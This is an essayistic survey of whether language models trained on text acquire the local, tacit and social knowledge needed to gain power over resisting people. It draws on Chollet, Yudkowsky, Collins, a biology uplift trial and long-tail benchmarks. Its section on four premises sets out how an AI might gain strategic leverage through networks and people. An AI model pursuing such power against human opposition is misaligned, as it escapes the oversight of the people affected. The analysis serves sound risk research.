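# Whether training on human text supplies the situated knowledge that power requires

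## What is the dispute about?

Situated knowledge is knowledge that works because its holder is in a particular place, body, organisation or set of relationships. A harbour pilot has it, and so does a clerk who knows which official to ring. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much of it a machine could have or pick up after learning mainly from written text, and whether that would be enough to gain power over people who resisted. The argument took its present shape in 2017, when François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, published an essay against the idea of runaway machine intelligence and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him. Language models hardly figured in that exchange, but they have since changed what each side has to show.

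### Language models and agents

A large language model is a program that learns by predicting text. As Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) describe in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and the training process then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce the error. Predicting the next line of a recipe, a contract or a medical case requires learning much more than that "morning" often follows "Good", and a large enough model with enough training text ends up with a compressed representation of the things people write about. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. In a second stage, post-training, developers reward the outputs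 they want and penalise the others.

The weights then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. Any newer or more specific information has to come from context, which a user supplies or the model finds while it works. For example, a model can explain from its training how deposits and insurance work in a warehouse lease, but it has to look up which warehouse in Gdańsk is empty this week. Developers therefore connect models to tools such as a web browser, a store of notes, an email account or a bank card. An AI agent is a language model that uses such tools to pursue a goal over many steps. To lease a warehouse, an agent would read the listings, write to the landlord, wait for an answer and pay the deposit.

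### Completing a task and having power

Power is the ability to get an outcome when other people resist it. An agent that leases a warehouse has completed a task, but it hasn't shown power, because the landlord wanted a tenant and the bank wanted its fee. Suppose the landlord then regrets the deal, the bank freezes the account and the city sends an inspector. If the agent can still use the building a month later, it has some power. Strategic leverage is power on the scale that worries people, meaning enough influence over outcomes to prevail against determined opponents.

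Skill at tasks doesn't guarantee strategic leverage, because people usually cooperate in ordinary business. The landlord mentions that the side door sticks, and the bank's form lists the required documents. People who want the deal to go through fill the gaps in a newcomer's situated knowledge, often without noticing, while opponents keep quiet or mislead. Even a long record of completed tasks is therefore only partial evidence of leverage.

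### The exchange of 2017

Chollet argued against the intelligence explosion hypothesis in "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". As the philosopher David Thorstad describes the hypothesis, artificial agents become able to improve their own intelligence, the improvement speeds up, and soon they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them. Chollet objected that this treats a mind as a brain in a jar. In a summary quoted in Flo Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that intelligence is "situational", that a brain is one piece of a system that also contains a body, an environment, other people and a whole culture, and that the environment is currently the bottleneck.

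Most of Chollet's examples are of minds in the wrong surroundings. He suggests that a newborn human brain put into an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it is built to expect hands, a sucking mouth and eyes on a moving head. Children who grow up in the wild cannot acquire language when they return. A gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing and a language of perhaps 5,000 words. And people with very high IQs do not run the world today, as they should if a lack of intelligence were what held everyone else back. Chollet infers that a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably achieve about as much as a clever contemporary. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

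In *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history. But he argued that scientific progress does accelerate, and that a simulated population of quite average people would speed it up further if there were more of them and they ran faster.

Yudkowsky responded to Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He knew of no major technical writer who had claimed that a mind can solve problems independently of its environment. He claimed instead that some minds do well across a very broad range of environments. Humans did not evolve for conditions on the Moon, but they can work there because it has enough in common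 with the Earth for past experience to remain a guide.

Yudkowsky makes the point precise with a coin. A fixed rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's Rule of Succession needs no prior knowledge of the bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of coming up heads, so it begins at one half and moves with the evidence. On the 73 per cent coin it will probably be near three quarters after a dozen flips and close to the right figure after a couple of hundred, and it can adapt to a 7 per cent coin as well. The fixed rule represents a local who knows only one coin, and Laplace's rule represents a newcomer who learns quickly. Yudkowsky claims that the newcomer's handicap is small, except when the first few flips are very important for survival. In a contest for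 power they may well be, because a newcomer who misjudges the first few officials may get no chance to deal with others.

Much of the reply concerns how much experience a mind needs. Even if it needs some experience of its surroundings, three days might be enough, or it might take three decades. Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from, and became far better than the best human players. The example is good evidence that human performance sets no ceiling. It is weaker evidence of how fast a machine could learn how a port or a ministry works, because Go fits entirely inside the computer and the program could lose any number of games without harm. Yudkowsky does allow for bottlenecks, and guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only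 fifty-fold, which is still a lot.

Chollet pointed to the narrowness of the AI of his day, programs that played Go or sorted images, as a sign that all intelligence is specialised. That evidence is now out of date, because a single language model writes code, edits prose and diagnoses patients. In a later post, which Alex Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet still argues for a limit. He calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound, so that past some point further improvement is marginal.

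A disagreement about human history also underlies the dispute. Yudkowsky often compares humans with chimpanzees, which have smaller brains and vastly less control over the world. But humans are genetically very close to other primates, and *Limits to Learning*, an essay that questions whether AI would come to dominate, cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who explains human success largely by accumulated culture. If Henrich is right, the chimpanzee comparison is poor evidence for what a better brain can do by itself, and it would matter a great deal who can absorb that culture and how fast.

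### Culture as training data

Chollet's examples of intelligence outside the brain included books, mathematics, science and the internet. Developers have since trained language models on much of that material. The newer reply to him starts from the fact that the culture he called external is now training data, and that an agent's environment is a network of accounts, messages, documents and programs where much of the world's business already happens. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call language models "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". The ratchet is the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term for the way knowledge accumulates over generations without anyone having to rebuild it from the start.

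Lukas Gloor accepted that surroundings decide what a mind can do, but drew the opposite conclusion from Chollet's. In an answer to Aleksi Liimatainen's *Is there a culture overhang?* (2022), Gloor wrote that an AI in the Stone Age would be bad at taking over the world because the tools around it, including the people it might manipulate, would be neither very useful nor reliable. A modern AI has better tools. Liimatainen suggested that an AI trained on culture would catch up with it fast and then have more trouble going further, since people have shaped culture to be easy to learn. This makes it harder for an AI to gain leverage, because its opponents can draw on the same culture and catching up would only bring it level with them. An edge would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from speed or from running a great many copies, the advantage Crivello stresses.

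Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow through a mixed society of people and agents. They think the picture of a lone superhuman mind is mistaken, and they do not expect one AI to take over. Their paper supports the claim about inheritance but not the claim about power.

Lupyan and colleagues emphasise the abstractions that people inherit through text. Very few people could invent number words, yet almost everyone learns them easily, and people who lack them struggle to represent exact quantities even when they live in a numerate culture. A vocabulary contains thousands of these ready-made abstractions. Text should also convey them best because so many people have used them in so many places, whereas a fact about one warehouse lacks that repetition.

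*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful account of the losses. A cultural technology, in their sense, lets people use what other people have found out, as writing, print and libraries do. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Large models also condense what they pass on, like a market price or an official statistic, which is useful because it leaves out most of the detail. A model tends to be most accurate about situations that are common in its training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. Two of the same writers, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, add in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that a model may give no sign that it is dealing with a rare or new situation, and that developers update the largest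 models only at long intervals.

Farrell and Shalizi also retell a case from the historian William Cronon in which some people profited from details that a grading system left out. Traders in nineteenth-century Chicago bought and sold grain by broad grades, so buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher-priced grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold to them. A person could have known every published rule of that market and missed this practice, and the advantage went to those with access to the bins.

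The dispute is also about how people discover things. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) distinguishes imitation, which passes on what others already know, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. A correct exam answer may come from either, and only a new situation can show which. Farrell and colleagues similarly distinguish cultural technologies from the human capacities they depend on: perceiving the world, acting on it, revising beliefs and setting new goals. In March 2025 they judged AI systems to be far from having these capacities, though they saw no barrier in principle.

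That description fits a bare language model better than an agent. An agent that tries a payment, reads the bank's refusal and changes its plan is in contact with the world, though only with the part that appears on a screen. The cultural-technology view is therefore strongest as a claim about the limits of what training supplies. It does not settle how much an agent can find out after training.

### The reply as four premises

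To get from training text to strategic leverage, the newer reply needs four premises:

1. Text carries much of the knowledge that gaining power requires.
2. An agent can look up the rest, learn it on the job or borrow it from people.
3. Computer networks reach the levers that matter, such as payments, orders, records and machines.
4. People will act on what comes to them through those networks.

If all four hold, and continue to hold when people resist, an AI could gain strategic leverage without a body or ties to a particular place. Some writers argue that AI could defeat humanity through digital means alone.

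The premises depend on one another. Thin training text matters less if agents learn quickly on the job. A valve that no network controls is still within reach if someone at the plant will turn it on request. People's willingness to act probably matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. Agents would often look things up by asking somebody and pull levers by instructing somebody, so much of the rest also fails if people stop answering.

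### Four things that may be missing

"Situated knowledge" covers several things, and they are not equally hard to come by. The warehouse will do as an example again.

Local knowledge consists of facts about particular people, places, stocks and moments, such as which lorries are running late tonight. The economist Friedrich Hayek called these "the particular circumstances of time and place". Most such facts are never published, and many go out of date before a developer trains the next model. But each is easy to state, and someone who knows it and is willing to share it can do so in one phone call.

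Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. For example, a dispatcher who hears a certain driver say "nearly there" allows another hour. The dispatcher could perhaps explain that rule if asked, but would have trouble explaining how a normal night sounds different from a bad one. A search will not find such knowledge. Getting it requires long observation, practice, or keeping the dispatcher employed.

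Embodied skill is know-how that someone exercises through a body and normally gains by practice, such as backing an articulated lorry up to a loading bay. A manual can describe the manoeuvre without giving anyone the ability to do it. An agent that lacks the skill can hire a driver, but then it has to get someone it cannot fully observe to do the job properly, which economists call the principal-agent problem.

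Standing is the trust, reputation, legal status or office that makes other people act on what someone says. It is not strictly a kind of knowledge, so an agent cannot get it by reading more. If a bank releases money only on the signature of a named director, an agent might know the bank's rules better than the director does and still be unable to sign. Evans and colleagues point out that institutions run on roles, and that a court works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. If so, standing may be easier to acquire than if it always depended on personal history, though someone still has to appoint the agent and can usually withdraw the appointment.

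## Can practical skill be learned from words alone?

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so, for example that Turin is in Italy, from knowing how to do something, such as swim or play the piano. The gap between a lorry driver's manual and a lorry driver's skill is one case of this distinction. Ryle argued against the "intellectualist legend", the view that know-how is only a kind of factual knowledge. If he was right, a machine could absorb every written fact about a craft and still lack the skill to practise it.

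### Ryle and Polanyi

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out Ryle's best-known argument, which is a regress. If people had to consider the right fact before they could act intelligently, they could never start, because considering a fact is itself something people do well or badly. To do it intelligently, they would first have to consider another fact, and so on without end. The usual reply is that people use facts without considering them. A woman leaving a room relies on her knowledge that the knob opens the door, but she doesn't think about it.

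Ryle also argued that no list of truths would make a stupid player clever as soon as he heard them, and this is harder to answer. Similarly, suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil may believe this, and it may be true, but he still can't swim. Philosophers who count know-how as factual knowledge reply that the pupil and the swimmer know the same fact, but only the swimmer knows it in a practical form. Carlotta Pavese, who holds this view, compares the practical form to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps the machine can already carry out. On that view, instructions are enough for a learner who can already perform every step. A trained cook can learn a new dish from a recipe, but someone who has never held a knife would learn very little from it.

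Michael Polanyi argued that we can know more than we can tell. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explains this through attention. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small muscular movements without noticing them. He can't list those movements, may hold a quite wrong theory of balance, and would wobble if he concentrated on them. Teaching doesn't remove the difficulty, because the teacher's hints only work if the pupil discovers for himself what the teacher could not say. Polanyi thought the same of recognition. Medical students read lists of symptoms, but they learn to diagnose at the bedside. British police had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness. The likeness was still only one clue among others, though the same witness might recognize the man himself at a glance.

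Polanyi's argument concerns what people can put into statements, but a language model also learns from examples, and for some skills the training text contains the performance itself. A good letter to a creditor demonstrates tact as well as providing facts about debt. The writer may be unable to say what makes it tactful, but a model can still learn the pattern from thousands of such letters. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense of the term. For other skills, such as swimming or tapping a patient's chest and listening, the text contains only descriptions.

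### The laser that nobody built from print

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure, spread between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. It was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members at length, and later visited the five North American laboratories that the technique had come from.

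Most of the British physicists first heard of the laser from a note in *New Scientist*, and later had journal articles, preprints and internal reports to read. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. In two cases physicists tried to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device, and they failed. One group that Collins heard of made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

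Secrecy is part of the explanation. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Physicists often answered all their visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. But the experts also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise. A second found them impossible to make. A third filed them roughly to shape from templates, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

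In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) return to another such detail, the length of a wire in a laser. A circuit diagram shows that the wire connects two parts, but not how long it should be. Physicists who worked from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, and the laser failed. Those who had contact with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept the wire short, and they didn't need to know why that helped. The field later explained the difference by inductance, a wire's opposition to rapid changes in current, and after that anyone could write down that the wire had to be short.

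The study covers a handful of laboratories and one new device, and Collins admits that he chose a field likely to illustrate his thesis. He doesn't claim that building the laser from print was impossible. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, although one American team began by phoning its authors to check the measurements. An AI agent could make the same call, but it is less certain that the authors would have answered. All but one of the twelve links that Collins traced rested on something besides laser-building, such as earlier exchanges of information or a mutual acquaintance. The exception began with only a letter and was fragile at first.

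### Unsaid, bodily and social knowledge

Collins later decided that "tacit knowledge" referred to several different things. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides it into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is unsaid only because someone is hiding it or nobody has realised that it matters, as with the short wire. Much of what programmers know about their own systems is probably like this. Text could supply any single piece of it once someone wrote it down, but never all of it at once, since, as Collins and Thorne point out, people keep doing new things and so keep creating unwritten knowledge. A model trained on text is therefore always behind by the time it takes people to notice this knowledge and publish it.

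Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Text can describe it and speed up practice, but can't replace practice. Collins finds nothing mysterious about it, and a robot could in principle acquire it by practising, as people do.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Knowledge Problem (2010) quotes a passage in which Collins contrasts balancing on a bicycle with riding one in traffic, which requires a grasp of what other road users expect. Collins calls this kind of knowledge the one real mystery, because individuals only borrow it and can't say in detail how they acquired it. His main example is language, which changes constantly without any one speaker deciding how. This example is awkward for sceptics about language models, because the models acquired fluent language from text. Writing seems able to convey a great deal of collective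 knowledge, at least about practices that people carry on in writing. The example doesn't show that writing can also convey how cyclists and drivers negotiate a particular junction in Naples.

### Fluency without practice

Collins's work also contains the best argument for expecting a lot from a machine trained only on words. From 1972 he studied the physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and for about a decade from the mid-1990s he spent more time with them than with his fellow sociologists. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their instruments, but he could talk physics with them over dinner rather well. He calls this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice, gained by talking with practitioners without doing the practice oneself.

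Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes two tests of his own knowledge of the field. In the first, which *Nature* reported in 2006, a physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another gravitational-wave physicist. Nine further physicists read both sets of answers and tried to say which were Collins's. Seven couldn't tell, and two took Collins for the physicist. In 2015 he repeated the exercise with eight new questions, and four specialists marked the answers out of 32. The specialists who answered averaged 27, Collins scored 25, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19, and two social scientists averaged 17. The samples are tiny, but it is striking that Collins, after years of talking with specialists, outscored people with careers in a neighbouring branch of physics.

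The idea grew out of a dispute about AI with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued that computers would never have human-like intelligence without bodies that move through the world as ours do. Collins replied that a society needs bodies to develop a language about chairs or tennis, but an individual can learn that language from the society without sharing its bodily form. He imagines a lion cub that can speak, which would learn to talk about chairs as the people who raised it do, even though its body is different from theirs. He also ran tests in which blind people pretended to be sighted. They did much better than sighted people who pretended to be blind, because blind people are surrounded by sighted people's conversation.

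If Collins is right, a language model doesn't need a body to understand surgery or welding well enough to discuss it with surgeons and welders, though it still couldn't operate or weld. Collins compares this interactional expertise to the knowledge that managers of technical projects have. It may be more useful for gaining power than the practical skill itself, since managers can hire people who have the skill.

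But Collins got his fluency from conversation, and it faded when he stopped mixing with the physicists. In 2015 he was sure that they had given a wrong answer about why one would build a detector underground. The accepted explanation had changed over the previous decade, and he had missed it. He could fill this gap with a short talk or a few emails, but it was much harder to recover his sense of whom to take seriously. When the first gravitational-wave signal arrived that September, he saved 104 of the physicists' emails from two days. They came from 45 people, and he knew only about 20 of them even roughly; he guesses that he would have known 40 a few years earlier. Without knowing the writers, he often couldn't tell how much weight a message deserved. He concludes that the written word's "meaning rests on a raft of previous social interactions". An agent with access to an organisation's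 email would start with the same handicap. It could read the whole archive in an afternoon, but it would recover only those relationships that had left a trace in writing.

### What Collins now thinks of language models

*Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) argues that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up in a society. Collins has since applied the argument to physics with Simon Thorne, a computer scientist. Collins had once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of detectors. One of them found it professionally done, but they recognised it as fringe work and decided to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style was wrong, and the citations stayed within a small circle. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such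 judgements mainly through talk inside closed groups, and that language models have no access to that talk, partly because they are not invited to join it.

They concede that a model might reach similar verdicts from the written record. This concedes more than they suggest, because an agent can look up whether a journal is obscure, a publication record is thin or citations are circular. Their argument is stronger when an idea or person is new and insiders have already formed a view but written nothing down.

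Collins and Thorne also claim that models seem to get cleverer because people have written down more of the answers, not because the models reason better. That may well explain sudden improvement on a famous puzzle, but it is doubtful as a general explanation, since developers also train models by rewarding correct solutions to problems, and those solutions need not be in print. Collins and Thorne are more open-minded about future models than this claim suggests. They can imagine a model that handles speech joining a community of physicists and learning from its conversation, as Collins did over 45 years. Like Collins, it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They think this gap matters because people learn from talk in a structured order, physics as a whole before the specialism, whereas language models learn from haphazardly gathered data. They add that a model that handles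 speech might one day have a similarly structured upbringing.

### Denning's case that tacit knowledge escapes machines

The computer scientist Peter Denning is much firmer in *Turing's Mistake* (2026). According to Taylor & Francis' announcement of the book, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he names five domains of tacit knowledge that elude machine learning: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. All five run into what he calls the representation problem. A computer can process only what someone has encoded for it, and nobody knows how to encode a violinist's knowledge of how to play.

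Denning's main historical evidence is Cyc, a project that set out in the 1980s to write common sense down as a list of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, and in his judgement these still didn't add up to the background an expert relies on. Cyc is good evidence for Ryle and Polanyi's views, but it is poor evidence about neural networks, because their developers don't write the knowledge down as facts. The representation problem as Denning states it would also rule out machines that recognise faces, since people can't say how they do that either. Denning expects neural networks to form a tacit knowledge of their own that humans will not understand. He still thinks networks of AI agents well below human general intelligence could cause severe problems, and he considers that a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

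### Does written help close the gap?

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of dangerous knowledge that is hard to pass on in writing. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing them depends partly on tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions: explicit knowledge can be passed on through documents and computer files, while tacit knowledge can't be passed on effectively by such means alone. In their summary for The Independent, they recall that the Manhattan Project's physicists at first expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. This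 shows that theory was not enough. It is less clear how much of the missing knowledge was tacit, because ordinary design work can also take thousands of people the first time it is done, even when all of it could be written down.

An experiment can separate these things better than history can. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of the day, and 76 to use the internet without language models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices worked alone in an equipped laboratory, without protocols or human help, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without their usual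 safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The difference between the groups was most visible in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, a gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant difference. Novices with models also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks.

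The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from using the models at the bench. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent on the core sequence, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

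The details complicate both sides of the argument. Specialists had expected cell culture to be hard without a mentor, because it relies on sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, so watching someone may have conveyed what text did not. The models did badly on a different task, molecular cloning, partly because they often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. A better model could avoid these factual errors without having more tacit knowledge, and the models in this trial are now more than a year out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and its stock, which a real beginner would have to obtain.

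Part of the difficulty was how the novices used the models. Four in ten never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, in biology done entirely on a computer, novices with language models beat novices without them on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four with expert scores. The models often did better still when working alone, so in those cases the novices were holding them back. In the lab, the models depended on the novices to do the physical work and had only the photographs and descriptions the novices chose to provide.

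## How much do language models know about particular places?

Facts about a place are easier to put into words than skills are. Somebody in a small town can write down who runs the planning office, which bridge floods and what people call the old dairy. But a model often can't state a fact that appeared only once in its training text. Researchers call facts that appear rarely in that text long-tail knowledge, and most of what there is to know about a particular town is of this kind.

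### Why models learn rare facts badly

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the reasons models learn rare facts poorly, starting with the training signal. Each time a fact comes up, training nudges the model's weights a little towards it. Ten thousand occurrences push the weights steadily in one direction, but if a fact comes up only ten times, the updates from the text in between may undo those nudges.

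A model's parameters, or weights, also have limited room. A model has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions, so the concepts overlap, and recalling one brings up traces of others. Common concepts have a strong enough signal to stand out from this interference, but rare ones often don't. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites estimates that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Storing the founding year of a town museum takes about nine bits if it could fall anywhere in five centuries. That is between two and five parameters, plus whatever it takes to tell this museum from all the others. Li also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data.

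When a model has learned a fact only weakly, a typical answer is usually a safer guess than a specific one. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, whom a model may take for a peasant. Similarly, a model that doesn't know the mayor of a small Polish town will tend to produce a plausible Polish name. A model can also lose specific answers at later stages, because post-training may teach it to hedge on obscure questions and some settings for generating text discard unlikely words, including correct ones.

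In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured the effect by counting, for each quiz question, the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The count is rough, since only about 60 per cent of the documents in a sample they checked held relevant information. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when the count was about ten, and more than 55 per cent when it was ten thousand.

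Suppose ten web pages give the year a village mill closed, and ten thousand give the year a famous bridge opened. On these figures, BLOOM would have about a one in four chance of getting the mill's year right and a better than even chance of getting the bridge's. Between ten and ten thousand documents, its accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points with each tenfold increase.

Two checks count against the possibility that obscure questions are simply harder. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30 per cent of its training text. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had once had many documents. By extending the trend line for model size, they estimated that a BLOOM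 model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, nearly six million times as many as it had, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

### How later models compare

For encyclopedic facts, that extrapolation now looks much too pessimistic. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated storing a fact from recalling it. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the text that led up to it in the original passage. To count as knowing the fact, the model must also answer newly worded questions in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

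GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without reasoning first, and 11 to 12 per cent with it. For Gemini 3 Pro, a fact's popularity affected recall more than storage. The model had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5 per cent from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63 per cent of the obscure ones and 85 per cent of the popular ones without reasoning. Reasoning before answering raised recall by 20 points for the obscure facts and 11 for the popular ones. Some of what looks like ignorance is therefore a failure to recall stored facts, which reasoning partly corrects.

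Wikipedia is a favourable case, though, because developers probably give it priority in training. Most facts about a county road or a village council never get that far. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, went further into the tail by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checking whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, a single formula explained about 60 per cent of the variation in quality, on a scale from 0 to 1:

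quality = σ(1.48 log<sub>10</sub> P + 0.46 log<sub>10</sub> S − 5.19)

Here P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The coefficients imply that making a model ten times larger makes up for the topic having roughly 1,600 times fewer scholarly works.

The largest model with a known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic, roughly thirty times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is far less than the six-million-fold increase estimated in 2022. The two tests differ, and references are an unusual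 kind of fact, so the comparison shows only that learning rarely covered topics looks less hopeless than it did then.

Li put questions at seven levels of obscurity to models of known size and date, and found that newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size. Developers do, however, fit more reasoning skill into a small model every year. *LMEnt* (2025) found that among small models, extra size helped with facts that occurred in at least 100 passages of the training text but barely helped with rarer ones.

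Li has also spent years asking each new model about a student hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o recognized the contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from a single year, and by April 2026 several models could list real ones from several consecutive years. The contest has a public archive, which most local institutions lack.

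### Counties, countries and languages

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) is the most direct test of local knowledge. It tests 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 counties in the United States. Of these questions, 6,120 come from the census and similar statistics, 4,000 from local forums on Reddit and 4,662 from local news. Answering from memory, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 52.5 per cent of the non-numerical questions right and 12.8 per cent of the numerical ones, where an answer had to be within 2 per cent of the true figure.

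The low numerical score matters less than it seems to, because few residents could give their county's median household income to within 2 per cent either, and anyone can look it up. The small benefit from web search is more surprising. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose only from 52.5 to 56.8 per cent on the non-numerical questions and didn't improve at all on the numerical ones. (The paper's abstract reports a gain of 13.6 points from search, but that figure matches a comparison with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.) GPT-4.1's score rose from 6.2 to 15.5 per cent on the numerical questions but fell from 47.0 to 35.6 per cent on the others.

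Gao and colleagues conclude that the design of these models is poorly suited to local knowledge. It seems at least as likely that the search tools of 2025 often failed to find the right page, or that the models misread it. All 13 models are now more than a year old, and an agent that can open one site after another is more likely to find local information than a model answering a quiz.

The amount of training text also varies by place. For *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues used a language model to label 5.6 million examples from ten public datasets by cultural content and by the place they concern. About 65 per cent of the web text for pre-training had cultural content. The share was much lower in post-training data: 12 per cent for examples of following instructions, 18 per cent for examples that teach a model which answers people prefer, and under 1 per cent for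 reasoning problems. The 65 per cent figure is probably too high, because the sample took the same number of documents from each language other than English, however small the language.

In the web text, the 50 places that came up most often in cultural content included only one each from Africa, North America and South America. The language of the text also affects which places appear. Of the Spanish cultural examples linked to a place, 32 per cent were linked to Spain and 13 per cent to Mexico, which has far more people. Requests for local information made up only 4,037 of about 4.6 million post-training examples and user conversations.

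It is less clear that post-training makes a model forget local facts. When Sahu and colleagues trained a small model on examples with cultural labels attached, its score rose by 8 points on a test of social norms and fell by 1 point on a test of everyday cultural facts. This is only one small model, but the result suggests that post-training affects how a model handles social norms more than what facts it knows.

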